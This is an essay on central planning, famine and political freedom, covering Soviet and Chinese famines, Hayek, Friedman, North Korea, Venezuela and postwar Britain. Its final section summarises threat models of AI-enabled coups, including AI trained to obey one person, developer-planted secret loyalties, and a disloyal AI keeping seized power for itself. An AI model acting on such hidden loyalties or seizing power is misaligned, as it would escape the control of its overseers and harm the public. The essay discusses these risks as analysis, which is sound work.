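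Accurate data might have helped a little. If Stalin really believed that the peasants were hiding grain, a reliable count would have shown him that they had none. But leaders who close a border to stop hungry people from leaving already know that the people are hungry. Markevich and colleagues hold the regime responsible either way, but leave open whether it meant to starve Ukrainians all along or chose, once the harvest had failed, to let them die rather than give up the grain.

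### China and the two-year-old harvest

The case for an information failure is much stronger for the Chinese famine, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. It followed the Great Leap Forward, the campaign to industrialise rapidly that Mao Zedong began in 1958. China's grain harvest fell from about 200 million tonnes that year to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960.

False reports helped cause this fall. Lin and Yang describe in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* how the government accepted absurdly high estimates of the 1958 harvest. Mao concluded that China had solved its grain problem and proposed growing grain on only a third of the sown land. In 1959 the area under grain fell by nearly 10 per cent. Millions of the best farm workers had also gone to make steel or build factories. Peasants could no longer leave their collectives, which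 Lin thinks removed the main reason for members to work hard.

Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to two policies, diverting resources from farming to industry and procuring so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well. That figure does not directly measure deaths. The government blamed the weather, and natural disasters did hit about 15 per cent of sown land during the famine, twice the earlier rate. But they also hit 13 per cent in 1962 and 1963, when harvests were recovering.

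Even after food production fell, China had enough food. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside kept about 2,330 calories per person per day in 1959, after state procurement. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,870 to do heavy work and raise healthy children. People starved because the food was in the wrong places. Meng and colleagues found that regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates, but only during the famine years.

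Meng and colleagues explain it by the way the government set its quotas. Officials often needed more than a year to establish how much a region had harvested, so they based each quota on harvests from two or more years earlier and collected it regardless of the current harvest. In the paper's example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. In a normal year the fertile region grows 250 tonnes and the poorer one 170. One year in five, both harvests are 20 per cent smaller. To feed everyone equally well on average, the planner takes a fixed 106 tonnes from the fertile region and 29 from the poorer one every year. The table shows a bad year.

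| Tonnes in a bad year | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Quota | 106 | 29 | 0 |
| Left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The region with the most grain goes hungry because it loses the most in a bad year and the quota isn't adjusted for the loss. Dividing the 336 tonnes equally would have given each place 112 tonnes, which is enough. The planner's only fault is using old data, since its goal is egalitarian and its arithmetic is correct.

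The government kept quotas rigid because local officials misreported harvests, understating them to keep grain for their villages or themselves and overstating them to win promotion. A quota that doesn't depend on officials' reports gives them less reason to lie, but it also prevents the planner from responding to honest reports. Meng and colleagues estimate how death rates rose with the gap between the harvest the government expected and the real one, then calculate how many people would have died with no gap. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to inflexible quotas.

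### What Beijing would not hear

Politics made the information worse. The party purged alleged rightists in 1957, so many capable officials were being "re-educated" when the famine began, leaving the government with fewer statisticians. Mao cut meetings of the Politburo's Standing Committee, which made nearly all procurement decisions, from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of possible famine, but that autumn's quotas did not reflect his warning. Many leaders attributed any fall in harvests to weak enforcement by local officials.

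In *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou (2016) finds from state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was quickly evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and still ordered the party to procure up to a third of the grain. He quotes Mao telling a secret meeting in March 1959 that it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Some historians think Mao was talking about cutting industrial projects. Other historians think that inflated harvest reports hid the extent of the famine from the leadership for its first two years, which would make more of the disaster an honest mistake.

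However, the state deliberately favoured cities over the countryside. City residents had a legal right to a grain ration, while farmers could keep only what remained after they met their quotas. Lin and Yang (2000), in *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959-61*, compared provinces and found that both urban bias and the fall in food supply raised death rates. In a province where the rural share of the population was 10 per cent higher, the famine death rate was 6.4 per cent higher. A 10 per cent drop in food per person raised the death rate by 4.7 per cent. In Sen's terms, farmers had a weaker entitlement to the food they had grown than city residents did.

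Provincial leaders also made choices. Sichuan's government kept sending large amounts of grain out of the province under the slogan "first the center", and in 1960 its death rate was 54 per 1,000, about five times the rate before the Great Leap. Jilin managed to reduce the grain it sent out, and its death rate that year was about 10 per 1,000. Lin and Yang warn that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of grain shipments from other radical policies, since the same leaders usually favored both.

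China even exported grain during the famine. Net exports reached a record 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, enough to feed about 22 million people for a year at the average rural requirement of 1,870 calories a day. In *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li (2017) compared death rates between counties that grew different mixes of crops and so faced different pressure to export. They attribute 12 per cent of the excess deaths to exports and five times as much, around 60 per cent, to the rise in procurement rates between 1957 and 1959.

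The famine ended in 1961, when the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began to import grain. It kept the slow quota system but cut procurement from almost 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965. There was no second famine. The planners' forecasts had not become much more accurate, but their errors no longer deprived villagers of food they needed to survive.

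### Cars for friends

A defender of planning might say that allocation was more rational in ordinary times than during famines. Gregory and Harrison write in *Allocation under Dictatorship* that before historians could read the Soviet archives, economists knew little about what Stalin wanted and tended to assume that technocrats had a powerful role. The allocation of vehicles is a good test of the defender's claim, because vehicles were extremely scarce and a record survives of who asked for them, why, and what they got.

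Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, studied 557 petitions for cars and trucks from 1933, the year famine deaths peaked. The government distributed most vehicles through quarterly plans, but anyone could also ask it directly for one from a reserve. A three-man commission under Molotov decided on these petitions. About 70 per cent of petitioners got nothing, and 14 per cent got everything they asked for.

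Lazarev and Gregory compared two accounts of the commission's aims. If it wanted more output, it should have favoured important industries, economic arguments and petitions that the planning agency supported. If it was buying loyalty, it should have favoured the party, the police, celebrities and people the leaders knew personally.

| Share of vehicles, 1933 | Through quarterly plans | Requested from the reserve | Granted from the reserve |
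|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 0.9% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Research institutions | 0.0% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Transport and communications | 4.2% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Timber and small-scale industry | 2.0% | 10.4% | 2.7% |

The data fit the account based on loyalty and contradict the one based on output. Petitioners gained most from having a top leader's support, being famous, or signing in their own name instead of their organisation's. Support from planners made no measurable difference, and petitioners who gave economic reasons did slightly worse than those who didn't. Lazarev and Gregory suggest that the commission preferred not to be bound by rules because a leader who follows rules has no favours to give.

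The commission discarded information it already had. Many petitions contained detailed calculations about production and about plans that would fail without transport. An adviser named Gorbachev, probably no relation of the later Soviet leader, usually underlined the petitioner's name and the number of vehicles and passed on little else. A program could have read every calculation, but the commission had shown no interest in the ones it received.

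The reserve handled only a minority of vehicles, although its share passed 30 per cent by 1940. The quarterly plans look more sensible, since they assigned 45 per cent of vehicles to farming and food. But ministers lobbied over those plans, and leaders often ignored them. Lazarev and Gregory (2002) found in *The wheels of a command economy* that decrees overturned the plans and that wholesalers kept vehicles for themselves or sent them to other customers.

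### Rations and factories

Food distribution in Soviet cities was closer to a formula. Drawing on archival research, the historian Elena Osokina describes in *Our Daily Bread* how the state ranked people in the early 1930s by their usefulness to industry. Workers in the main industrial centres and the most important factories came first. Workers in small towns and light industry got less, office staff and dependants usually got less again, and most peasants were left out of the system. The planners did roughly what a program maximising industrial output would do. They treated food as an input and gave it to the people whose work mattered most to the plan.

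Defenders of the Soviet plan can say that this sacrifice built an industrial country. The economic historian Robert Allen made the best case for this in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argued that the Soviet economy grew quickly compared with other countries that started out poor, that living standards had begun to improve by the late 1930s, and that investment in heavy industry, together with jobs for under-employed peasants, explains much of the growth. But he thought the investment plans would have worked nearly as well without collectivisation, if peasants had kept their farms and sold their grain. If he is right, most of the famine deaths were unnecessary for industrialisation.

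Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski judged Stalin's policies less favourably. They modelled how the economy would have developed if the trends of tsarist Russia had continued, and found that his policies imposed large welfare losses on people who lived through the 1930s, with some gains for later generations. A zero discount rate can require this kind of transfer between generations. Markevich and colleagues point out that the calculation leaves out the famine's toll because the data were too poor, so the welfare losses cover lost consumption but not several million deaths.

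The planners' own statistics would have shown a quick recovery. Grain output in Ukrainian areas was back in line with other areas by 1936, apparently in part because Moscow sent extra tractors to make up for the missing workers, but the rural population had not recovered by 1939.

### Which deaths could better computation have prevented?

No study divides the deaths neatly into mistakes and choices, and none gives a separate figure for false reports. The estimates in the table can't be added together because they come from different models and the Chinese ones overlap. The figure for political zeal is from work by James Kung and Shuo Chen, as reported by Meng and colleagues.

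| Cause | Estimated share of famine deaths | Would better computation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| China: inflexible quotas (Meng and colleagues) | 32–43% | Yes, if leaders had accepted the new figures |
| China: political zeal in procurement (Kung and Chen) | about 16% | Probably not |
| China: grain exports (Kasahara and Li) | 12% | Only by making the cost plain |
| Three Soviet republics: harsher treatment of Ukrainians (Markevich and colleagues) | 77% | No |
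| Three Soviet republics: remaining deaths | 23% | Partly |

Inflexible quotas would account for 5 to 19 million Chinese deaths, depending on which estimate of the total death toll is right. Satellites can now estimate harvests without relying on local officials, and a modern planner could revise every quota within hours. Accurate reports in 1958 might also have stopped Mao from cutting the area under grain, which would have saved more lives. But some of the inflexibility came from leaders who refused to believe bad news, and a faster computer would not have changed their minds. Even so, better information could have prevented a very large number of deaths, which critics of planning overlook when they say the famines were simply crimes.

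In the Soviet case, by contrast, estimates by Markevich and colleagues imply that better computation could have prevented at most about a quarter of the famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. That share would be larger if Davies and Wheatcroft are right about the weather. But a program that carried out the 1928 targets exactly would still have left Ukrainians with less food than their neighbours, and would have taken the extra grain from them more reliably than Stalin's officials did.

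Both governments' stated aim was to leave villagers enough food to be productive workers. By that standard, starving farm workers was a mistake that an optimising program would have detected. But as in the grain example, this aim doesn't protect people who can't work. In China the death rate was highest among old people and young children, who are the most vulnerable in any famine.

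## How does control of jobs and goods become control of people?

The villagers who starved in Ukraine and China had almost no one else to turn to for help, because the state that took their grain also ran their farms, supplied their shops and stopped them from leaving. Classical liberals think such dependence is dangerous even where everybody eats well. Whoever controls all the jobs and goods can withhold them from people who disobey, and perfect harvest forecasts would not weaken that power.

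### From means to ends

The best-known version of this argument is in Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote it in wartime Britain, where many people hoped that planning would continue after the war and often assumed that it could be confined to the economy. Hayek thought a government that ran the economy couldn't leave religion, politics and private life alone, because people need material things for nearly everything they care about. A newspaper needs paper, a congregation needs a building, and a woman who wants to live near her sick father needs a flat and a job in his town.

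In a market, each newspaper has to find the money for its paper, but nobody has to approve the purpose. Under a full central plan, somebody must decide how much paper each newspaper gets. If editors ask for 150 tonnes and the country has 100, even an official with no political views has to judge which newspapers matter most. Equal shares would favour small newspapers over popular ones. Hayek wrote that whoever takes charge of the means "must determine which ends shall be served" (quoted in DBx, 2022, *Bonus Quotation of the Day*).

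Under Lange's proposal, a planner would pay people in money, keep the shops open and let purchases steer production. This answers much of the objection for bread and shoes, but less of it for newsprint, meeting halls and broadcasting time, which people need in order to persuade others. The planner would also still be the only supplier, whereas Hayek pointed out that a customer refused by one seller can usually go to another. He conceded that private economic power can be coercive but wrote, in a passage that FEE reproduces, that it is "never control over the whole life of a person". Jobs raise the same problem. A planner who wants fewer teachers has to cut their pay or turn applicants away, and a rejected applicant has no other school system to try.

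Hayek thought a wealthy society could guarantee everybody enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy, so he could have accepted region B's 40 tonnes of grain. But he objected to a state that decides what everyone does and receives above that minimum.

He also doubted that elections would keep such a state in check. People who agree that there should be a plan may disagree about everything in it, and he compared them to travellers who commit to a journey before choosing a destination. A parliament can settle a budget by compromise, but a plan made that way won't be consistent, because the steel that one group wins for railways is steel that another group needs for housing. So parliament hands the work to experts, and voters tired of delay begin to want a leader who will force a decision.

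Hayek expected unscrupulous people to end up running a planned economy. A leader needs a large, united following, and he thought it easiest to unite people around crude values or a common enemy. Carrying out the plan will also sometimes require cruelty, such as taking grain from hungry villages. Officials with scruples refuse or resign, and those who comply get promoted. Hayek quoted the economist Frank Knight, who thought people who dislike power were about as likely to hold it in such a system as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping master on a slave plantation. Mao's dismissal of Peng Dehuai, who had warned him of famine, fits the pattern. But Hayek assumed that nobody outside the system could remove these officials, and he needed the earlier argument about parliaments to show that planning would bring this about.

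### Who pays for dissent?

Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the Russian Revolution and then lost a power struggle with Stalin, reached a similar conclusion although he supported state ownership. *Revolution Betrayed* (1937) describes Communists whom the party had expelled and no workplace would hire. Trotsky wrote that they face slow starvation where the state is the only employer. The old socialist rule that people who don't work don't eat, he said, had been replaced by "who does not obey shall not eat". He blamed the officials who had taken over the state. He wanted free elections, open criticism and competing soviet parties, with industry still in public hands.

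Poland shows that a state can't always silence its opponents by threatening their livelihoods, even when it employs most workers. In 1980 and 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity gained about ten million members, most of whom worked for the state. But Polish peasants still owned most of the farmland, and the Catholic Church gave the opposition buildings, contacts and some protection, so people had more sources of support outside the state than Soviet citizens did. The government suppressed the movement with martial law in December 1981, and many activists lost their jobs.

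The American economist Milton Friedman argued that political dissent depends on where dissenters can get money. In a capitalist country, someone with an unpopular idea needs to persuade only a few rich people to pay for a magazine or a campaign, but in a fully socialist one, they must persuade the government to fund its own critics. Friedman noted that even a well-meaning government with a fund for subversive propaganda could not afford to pay everyone who asked, so it would have to choose whom to fund. Critics who had money would still need paper from a state mill and a hall from a state landlord. When one authority holds both economic and political power, he wrote, "the only protection of political freedom is the goodwill of those in power", as quoted by the Hoover Institution.

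In the essay reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman called competitive capitalism necessary for political freedom but not sufficient. He knew that private employers could punish dissent too. After 1947, Hollywood studios blacklisted writers they suspected of communism. The blacklist wrecked careers, but some of the writers kept selling scripts under false names, and Dalton Trumbo won an Oscar that way.

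Recent politics gives some support to Friedman's point about money. In *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (2025), Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky describe how businesses helped fund the opposition that won Kenya's 2002 election, and paid for tents, heaters and food for Ukrainians protesting election fraud in 2004. In Senegal, parties without independent funds were more likely to ally themselves with the government. In Russia, Vladimir Putin's government jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky after he began to fund opposition parties, and by the late 2000s most Russian parties relied on the Kremlin for money. The state didn't need a planned economy to do this, only the power to ruin any business owner it chose.

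### Planners with interests of their own

Economists have modeled these arguments by dropping the assumption, made by Lange and many of his successors, that the planner wants what is good for the public. In *The Politics of Market Socialism* (1994), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that proposals for market socialism rely on a government that cares about efficiency, but that real politicians, including elected ones, would use state firms to create jobs for supporters and reward friendly regions.

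In an earlier working paper, Shleifer and Vishny explained why planners might want shortages. A state firm's profits go to the treasury, but officials can pocket bribes from customers who want scarce goods. Suppose, for example, that a good costs 2 to make, ten people would pay at least 2 for it, and buyers will pay 1 more each time the supply falls by one unit. An honest planner would make ten. If the official price is 4 and officials supply only four units, buyers will pay up to 8 each, so the officials collect 4 in bribes on each unit, or 16 in total. Supplying three units or five would bring in 15. If the government then raises the official price to 6, hoping to encourage production, the officials collect the most in bribes by supplying only three.

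A competent planner will avoid chronic shortages only if it wants to. Perfect software wouldn't prevent shortages when officials already know how to make enough goods and don't want to. Rulers who care more about obedience than money can also have a reason to keep goods scarce, because nobody needs a favour when the shops are full. Stalin's commission on cars, for example, could hand out favours only because cars were scarce.

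In reply, the market socialists Bardhan and Roemer (1994) argued in *On the Workability of Market Socialism* that a socialist country could take its firms out of state control, and that a democratic socialist state could deal with inefficiency better than capitalism does. They may well be right, but their proposal protects people by giving up the central control that a full plan requires.

The second model, from *Markets versus governments* (2008) by Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, is more favorable to central control. It starts from the same trade-off as Mirrlees, between insuring people against low earnings and giving them a reason to work. A government can collect information about everybody and force the lucky to support the unlucky, which markets can't do. Under a benevolent ruler, the central system would always do at least as well as the market, since it could copy the market's results.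 But a ruler can also use the information and power that make redistribution possible to take everything.

In the model, citizens can replace a ruler who does this, so they keep the ruler honest by paying an income that is worth more than one big theft. A simplified version shows how large the income has to be. Let S be what a ruler could seize in one year before losing office, and let δ (delta) be the value of next year's money relative to this year's, so that a patient ruler has a δ close to 1. The yearly payment x must satisfy

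x ≥ (1 − δ) × S

If the ruler could seize 100 and δ is 0.9, a payment of 10 a year is enough. If courts and auditors limit the theft to 30, the payment drops to 3. An impatient ruler with a δ of 0.5 who could seize 100 would need 50. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where rulers gain less and less from extra income, the payment is only about 1 per cent of output.

The central system therefore does better when rulers are patient and institutions restrain them. It also does better when people face large risks and can protect themselves only by saving or working more. It does worse when people have little need of insurance, and it can do worse when they fear risk intensely. In one version of the model, they respond to that fear by working harder, which leaves more output for a ruler to seize, so the ruler must be given more not to seize it. In another, they insure one another informally,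 and nobody cheats because they fear exclusion from the group so much. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu and colleagues leave out the knowledge problem and treat the ruler as a single actor with no rival branch of government.

This result depends on citizens being able to remove the ruler, and Hayek, Trotsky and Friedman thought a full planner could prevent that. The model doesn't include this possibility, but it is easy to add. If a ruler who seizes everything stays in office each year with probability q and can seize everything again, the payment must be at least 100 × (1 − δ) / (1 − qδ). With δ at 0.9, the required payment rises quickly as q increases.

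| Ruler's yearly chance of surviving in office after the theft | Payment needed to prevent it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 90% | 53 |
| 100% | 100 |

If control of food and jobs makes the ruler impossible to remove, citizens have nothing left to bargain with.

### Food and loyalty

North Korea comes closest to Trotsky's description. For decades the state supplied most people who didn't farm with grain at token prices, in amounts that depended on age and occupation. It also sorts families politically by what their ancestors did under Japanese rule and in the Korean War, a system called *songbun*. A United Nations commission of inquiry heard more than 80 witnesses in public and held over 240 confidential interviews. In 2014 it concluded that the state had used food to control the population and had put people it considered essential to the regime ahead of those it considered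 expendable. North Korea refused to cooperate and rejected the findings. Most of the witnesses had fled the country, so they were not a typical sample.

When North Korea's ration system broke down in the famine of the 1990s, many people survived by trading in informal markets. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland surveyed more than 1,600 refugees for *Witness to Transformation* (2011). Refugees who had depended on trade tended to think worse of the regime and were more willing to share their views with others. Independent income may have made them bolder, or they may have taken up trading because they were already bolder. The government acted as if the markets threatened it, and in 2005 it banned private grain sales and tried to bring rations back.

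Venezuela is a weaker case because much of its economy stayed private, but the evidence is better. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government circulated a list of several million voters who had signed petitions to remove him. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and colleagues, 2011) matched the names to household surveys and found that after the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. These penalties were far less severe than starvation, probably in part because signers could still work for private employers.

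Under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, food became part of the system. From 2016 local committees closely tied to the ruling party distributed boxes of subsidised food, and in 2017 the government introduced the Fatherland Card, an identity card that people used to claim benefits. In 2018 Reuters reported that the card's database had fields for income, medical history, party membership and whether a person had voted. During that May's presidential election, the party set up stands near polling stations where voters could scan their cards, many of them hoping for a prize that Maduro had promised. The UN human rights office, which conducted 558 interviews for a 2019 report, heard that committees left people off the food lists because they didn't support the government.

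The food boxes did not secure a lasting majority for Venezuela's government. In July 2024 the opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate winning about two thirds of the vote. The authorities declared Maduro the winner anyway and arrested protesters. Depending on the government for food may keep people quiet between elections, but a government that lets them vote in secret can't be sure of their loyalty.

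### Counting the exceptions

North Korea and Venezuela could just have unusually bad governments. If control of jobs and goods generally leads to control of people, politically free countries with planned economies should be rare or short-lived. Several researchers have tested this, and their results depend on how they define capitalism. Friedman wrote about economic freedom, which researchers usually measure with an index that also covers taxes, trade and sound money. Hayek wrote about private ownership of the means of production, which a country can combine with high taxes.

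Lawson and Clark (2010) examined Friedman's version of the argument in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, using data on up to 123 countries from 1970 on. They found few countries with relatively high political freedom and relatively low economic freedom, and the number of these exceptions fell over time.

*You have nothing to lose but your chains?* (Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith, 2024) tests Hayek's hypothesis that state control of the economy leads to a loss of political freedom. It compares ratings of state ownership and political liberties from V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate countries' institutions. Their working paper (Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith, 2023), which uses data going back to 1789, finds one robust case of political freedom under heavy or complete state ownership, which is Belarus in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.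 A few more exceptions appeared when they included mixed economies with moderate to heavy state ownership. In *The Road to Serfdom Runs Through Both Parties* (The Daily Economy, 2026), Smith concludes that no country has sustained a high level of political freedom under socialism. He also reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz has called Hayek's hypothesis "wrong".

The pattern is strong, but it rests on fewer independent cases than the long period suggests. Most countries with nearly complete state ownership were communist states that copied Soviet institutions or had Soviet troops stationed there, so they are closer to one case than to dozens.

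Economic and political freedom may also go together because something else encourages both. In *Capitalism and freedom?*, Pryor (2010) found them highly correlated around 2000, but his evidence on changes during the nineteenth century went against Friedman. He suggested that education might encourage both. Kapás and Czeglédi, in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, review many studies and find no agreement about which freedom causes the other. One of them, covering 78 countries, found that higher income led to political freedom but economic freedom did not.

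Using data on 130 countries from 1970 to 2005, Kapás and Czeglédi support a narrower claim, that a country which already has political freedom needs economic freedom to keep it. This version matters most to a democracy considering full central planning. But few democracies in those years came close to that, so the evidence is mostly about milder restrictions on economic freedom.

### Did dictators choose planning?

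Critics of Hayek can also argue that dictatorship leads to planning. The Bolsheviks had outlawed their rivals years before the first Five-Year Plan, and China's Communists took power in a civil war before they planned anything on a national scale. Dictatorship came first in both cases, so planning can't have caused it. Eastern European countries got both one-party rule and planning under Soviet influence. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (2015) gives reasons to expect political systems to shape economic ones, such as the checks and balances in free countries that limit what politicians can take.

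Sinanoglu and colleagues describe how many African leaders of the 1960s and 1970s expanded the state's economic role because they feared that independent business owners might become rivals. These leaders took over property that colonisers had left behind and controlled licences, imports and bank credit.

This is a serious problem for the claim that planning turns democracies into dictatorships. It is less of a problem for the claim that economic control gives rulers power over people, because those leaders wanted control in order to gain that power. They could have been wrong about how much it would help, but many of their opponents did run out of money. Only a democracy that chose planning can test the first claim.

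### Britain under a plan

The British government controlled jobs and goods for about a decade. In May 1940 Parliament gave it power over all persons and property. Officials rationed food, allocated raw materials and divided workers between the armed forces and industry according to a national manpower budget. From 1941 many workers couldn't leave their jobs without permission, and the state conscripted unmarried women in their twenties. Britain was less free than in peacetime. The government interned suspects without trial and closed the communist newspaper the *Daily Worker* for more than a year and a half, and there was no general election between 1935 and 1945. But members of parliament were still able to force a vote of no confidence in Winston Churchill in July 1942, and voters were able to remove him in 1945.

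Churchill warned during the 1945 election campaign that a socialist government would need some kind of Gestapo. Labour won, and many of its members wanted the policies that Hayek's book condemned (Dallas Fed, 1999). The new government nationalised the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel. It rationed bread, which no wartime government had done, and in 1947 it brought back the power to direct people into jobs, though officials hardly ever used it. No Gestapo appeared, and voters cut Labour's majority to five seats in 1950 and put it out of office in 1951. The Conservatives ended food rationing in 1954.

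Critics of Hayek argued in 1945 that the alternative to dictatorship was a government answerable to its people, whatever it did to competition. Britain's experience supports them. It is also awkward for Hayek's idea that the worst people get to the top, since Clement Attlee, who led the Labour government, left office after losing an election.

Hayek's defenders reply that Britain never went far enough to test his argument. The nationalised industries made up roughly a fifth of the economy. Farms, shops, most factories and the newspapers stayed in private hands, so a person who criticised the government could still earn a living and find a printer. Almost everybody also shared the aim of the wartime controls, and Hayek had accepted that a free society may put a single purpose above all others in a war. In a preface to a 1956 edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, he added that the damage would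 be slow, because the most important effect of government control was on people's character.

The argument that Hayek's claim covers only an almost complete plan is strong, but it weakens the warning many readers took from the title of *The Road to Serfdom*, that partial planning leads to full planning. Britain moved partway toward full planning and then turned back. Kenworthy's *The Good Society* describes how public ownership tended to grow in rich democracies until about 1980, when Britain, New Zealand and Australia began to sell state firms aggressively. These countries don't refute the narrower claim, but they also don't show that a democracy could survive an almost complete plan. The British voters who grew tired of rationing in 1950 depended on the state for their meat, but most of them did not also depend on it for their wages.

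## What would algorithms add to a planner's power?

Stalin and Mao controlled nearly all the food and jobs in their countries, but they still needed millions of clerks, soldiers and farmers to run the plan. Some of these people protected others, like the Chinese officials who understated harvests to keep grain in their villages. Software that did the work of clerks and soldiers would remove this protection, and it might also strengthen a planner in ways that have little to do with better calculation.

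Most of these changes are forecasts. So far, researchers have mainly seen governments use AI for surveillance and censorship. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the Chinese authorities monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang with biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, lists pooled data and weak oversight among the features that help authoritarian rule. Democracies have systems with these features too, and a system doesn't need to be advanced or accurate to help authoritarian rule.

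### Orders that nobody can refuse

A ruler who gives a cruel or illegal order needs other people to carry it out. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of the KGB's special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting a small group replace the soldiers and officials whose support it needs today. Davidson discusses the argument in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

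*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways to gain control of such machines. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey one person instead of the law. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that the AI behaves normally until the person it serves calls on it. A country with much better hackers could take over another country's systems.

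A planner already in office wouldn't need a coup, but would need orders to be obeyed. Suppose that cutting off a rebellious town's rations takes the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12 per cent. Replacing 18 of them with software that always obeys raises it to 81 per cent. Real officials don't decide independently, since a refusal can encourage others to refuse and an arrest can frighten them into complying. But replacing many people with copies of one program still removes most of the separate chances for someone to refuse.

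If every office used a copy of the same program, and its developers had trained it never to cut off a town's food, every copy would refuse an order to do so. No human civil service could guarantee that. The danger therefore depends on who trains the system and who can retrain it.

It's also easy to overrate human conscience. Soviet officials collected the grain in 1932, and enough Chinese officials enforced the quotas that millions starved. Mature democracies have had almost no coups, and no one has yet staged one using AI. 80,000 Hours hopes that militaries will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but worries that competition or a conflict between great powers could rush them. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with few people left to keep it in check, so a disloyal AI could easily keep the power for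 itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it wouldn't reassure anyone else.

### Citizens the state can do without

Rulers also depend on people for work and taxes. In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because their work brings in money and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. If AI does nearly all the work, the return on schools, clinics and wages disappears. Drago and Laine expect governments to stop paying for these unless something else forces them to continue.

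In the grain example, the program that maximised output fed the two regions only because fed workers produced goods. If machines did the work instead and ran on fuel made from grain, with each tonne yielding 4 units of output, the program would send all 100 tonnes to the machines and none to either region, for 400 units. Guaranteeing each region its 40 tonnes would leave 20 for the machines and cut output to 80 units. That is a fall of 80 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when people did the work.

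But if the machines also raised the harvest from 100 tonnes to 1,000, feeding both regions would take 8 per cent of output, about the same share as before. So automation makes supporting people take a larger share of output only if what they need stays scarce. Even with the larger harvest, the planner would have no reason of its own to feed them.

Drago and Laine compare this future with states that depend on oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers like Oman's built welfare states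 because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless, so a ruler who had provided welfare to keep the peace could stop.

The evidence that oil brings a political "resource curse" is mixed. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) found that results differ a lot between regions and that substantial evidence goes against a political curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such curse in data going back to 1800. Andersen et al. reanalysed those data and concluded that oil has hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980, after governments in developing countries began to capture oil income that had gone to foreign companies. This fits the theory fairly well, since the curse appears when the money reaches the rulers.

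Norway is the best counterexample. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue, and the country has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A democracy that automated its economy might therefore keep its welfare state, though a dictatorship would be much less likely to build one.

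Another objection, that AI isn't much like oil, is a good argument about private companies, because a rival can always build a better or cheaper model and competition could pass the gains on to consumers. But people under a full central plan would benefit little from such competition, because the planner has no domestic rivals.

Strikes would also lose their force. Poland's government had to negotiate with Solidarity in 1980 because the union's members could stop the shipyards and factories. In an automated country, production would continue even if workers walked out.

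### One AI for everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model shows how AI could favour central ownership by making local knowledge easier to transfer. The computer engineer Wei Dai had already reached a similar conclusion by considering conflicts of interest within companies. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that a bigger company can spread its fixed costs over more customers, but has to spend more on supervisors, audits and bonus schemes because its employees have interests of their own. These costs grow faster than the workforce, which limits how large companies become. Copies of one AI that all served the same person would have no conflicting interests, so they could trust what they told one another.

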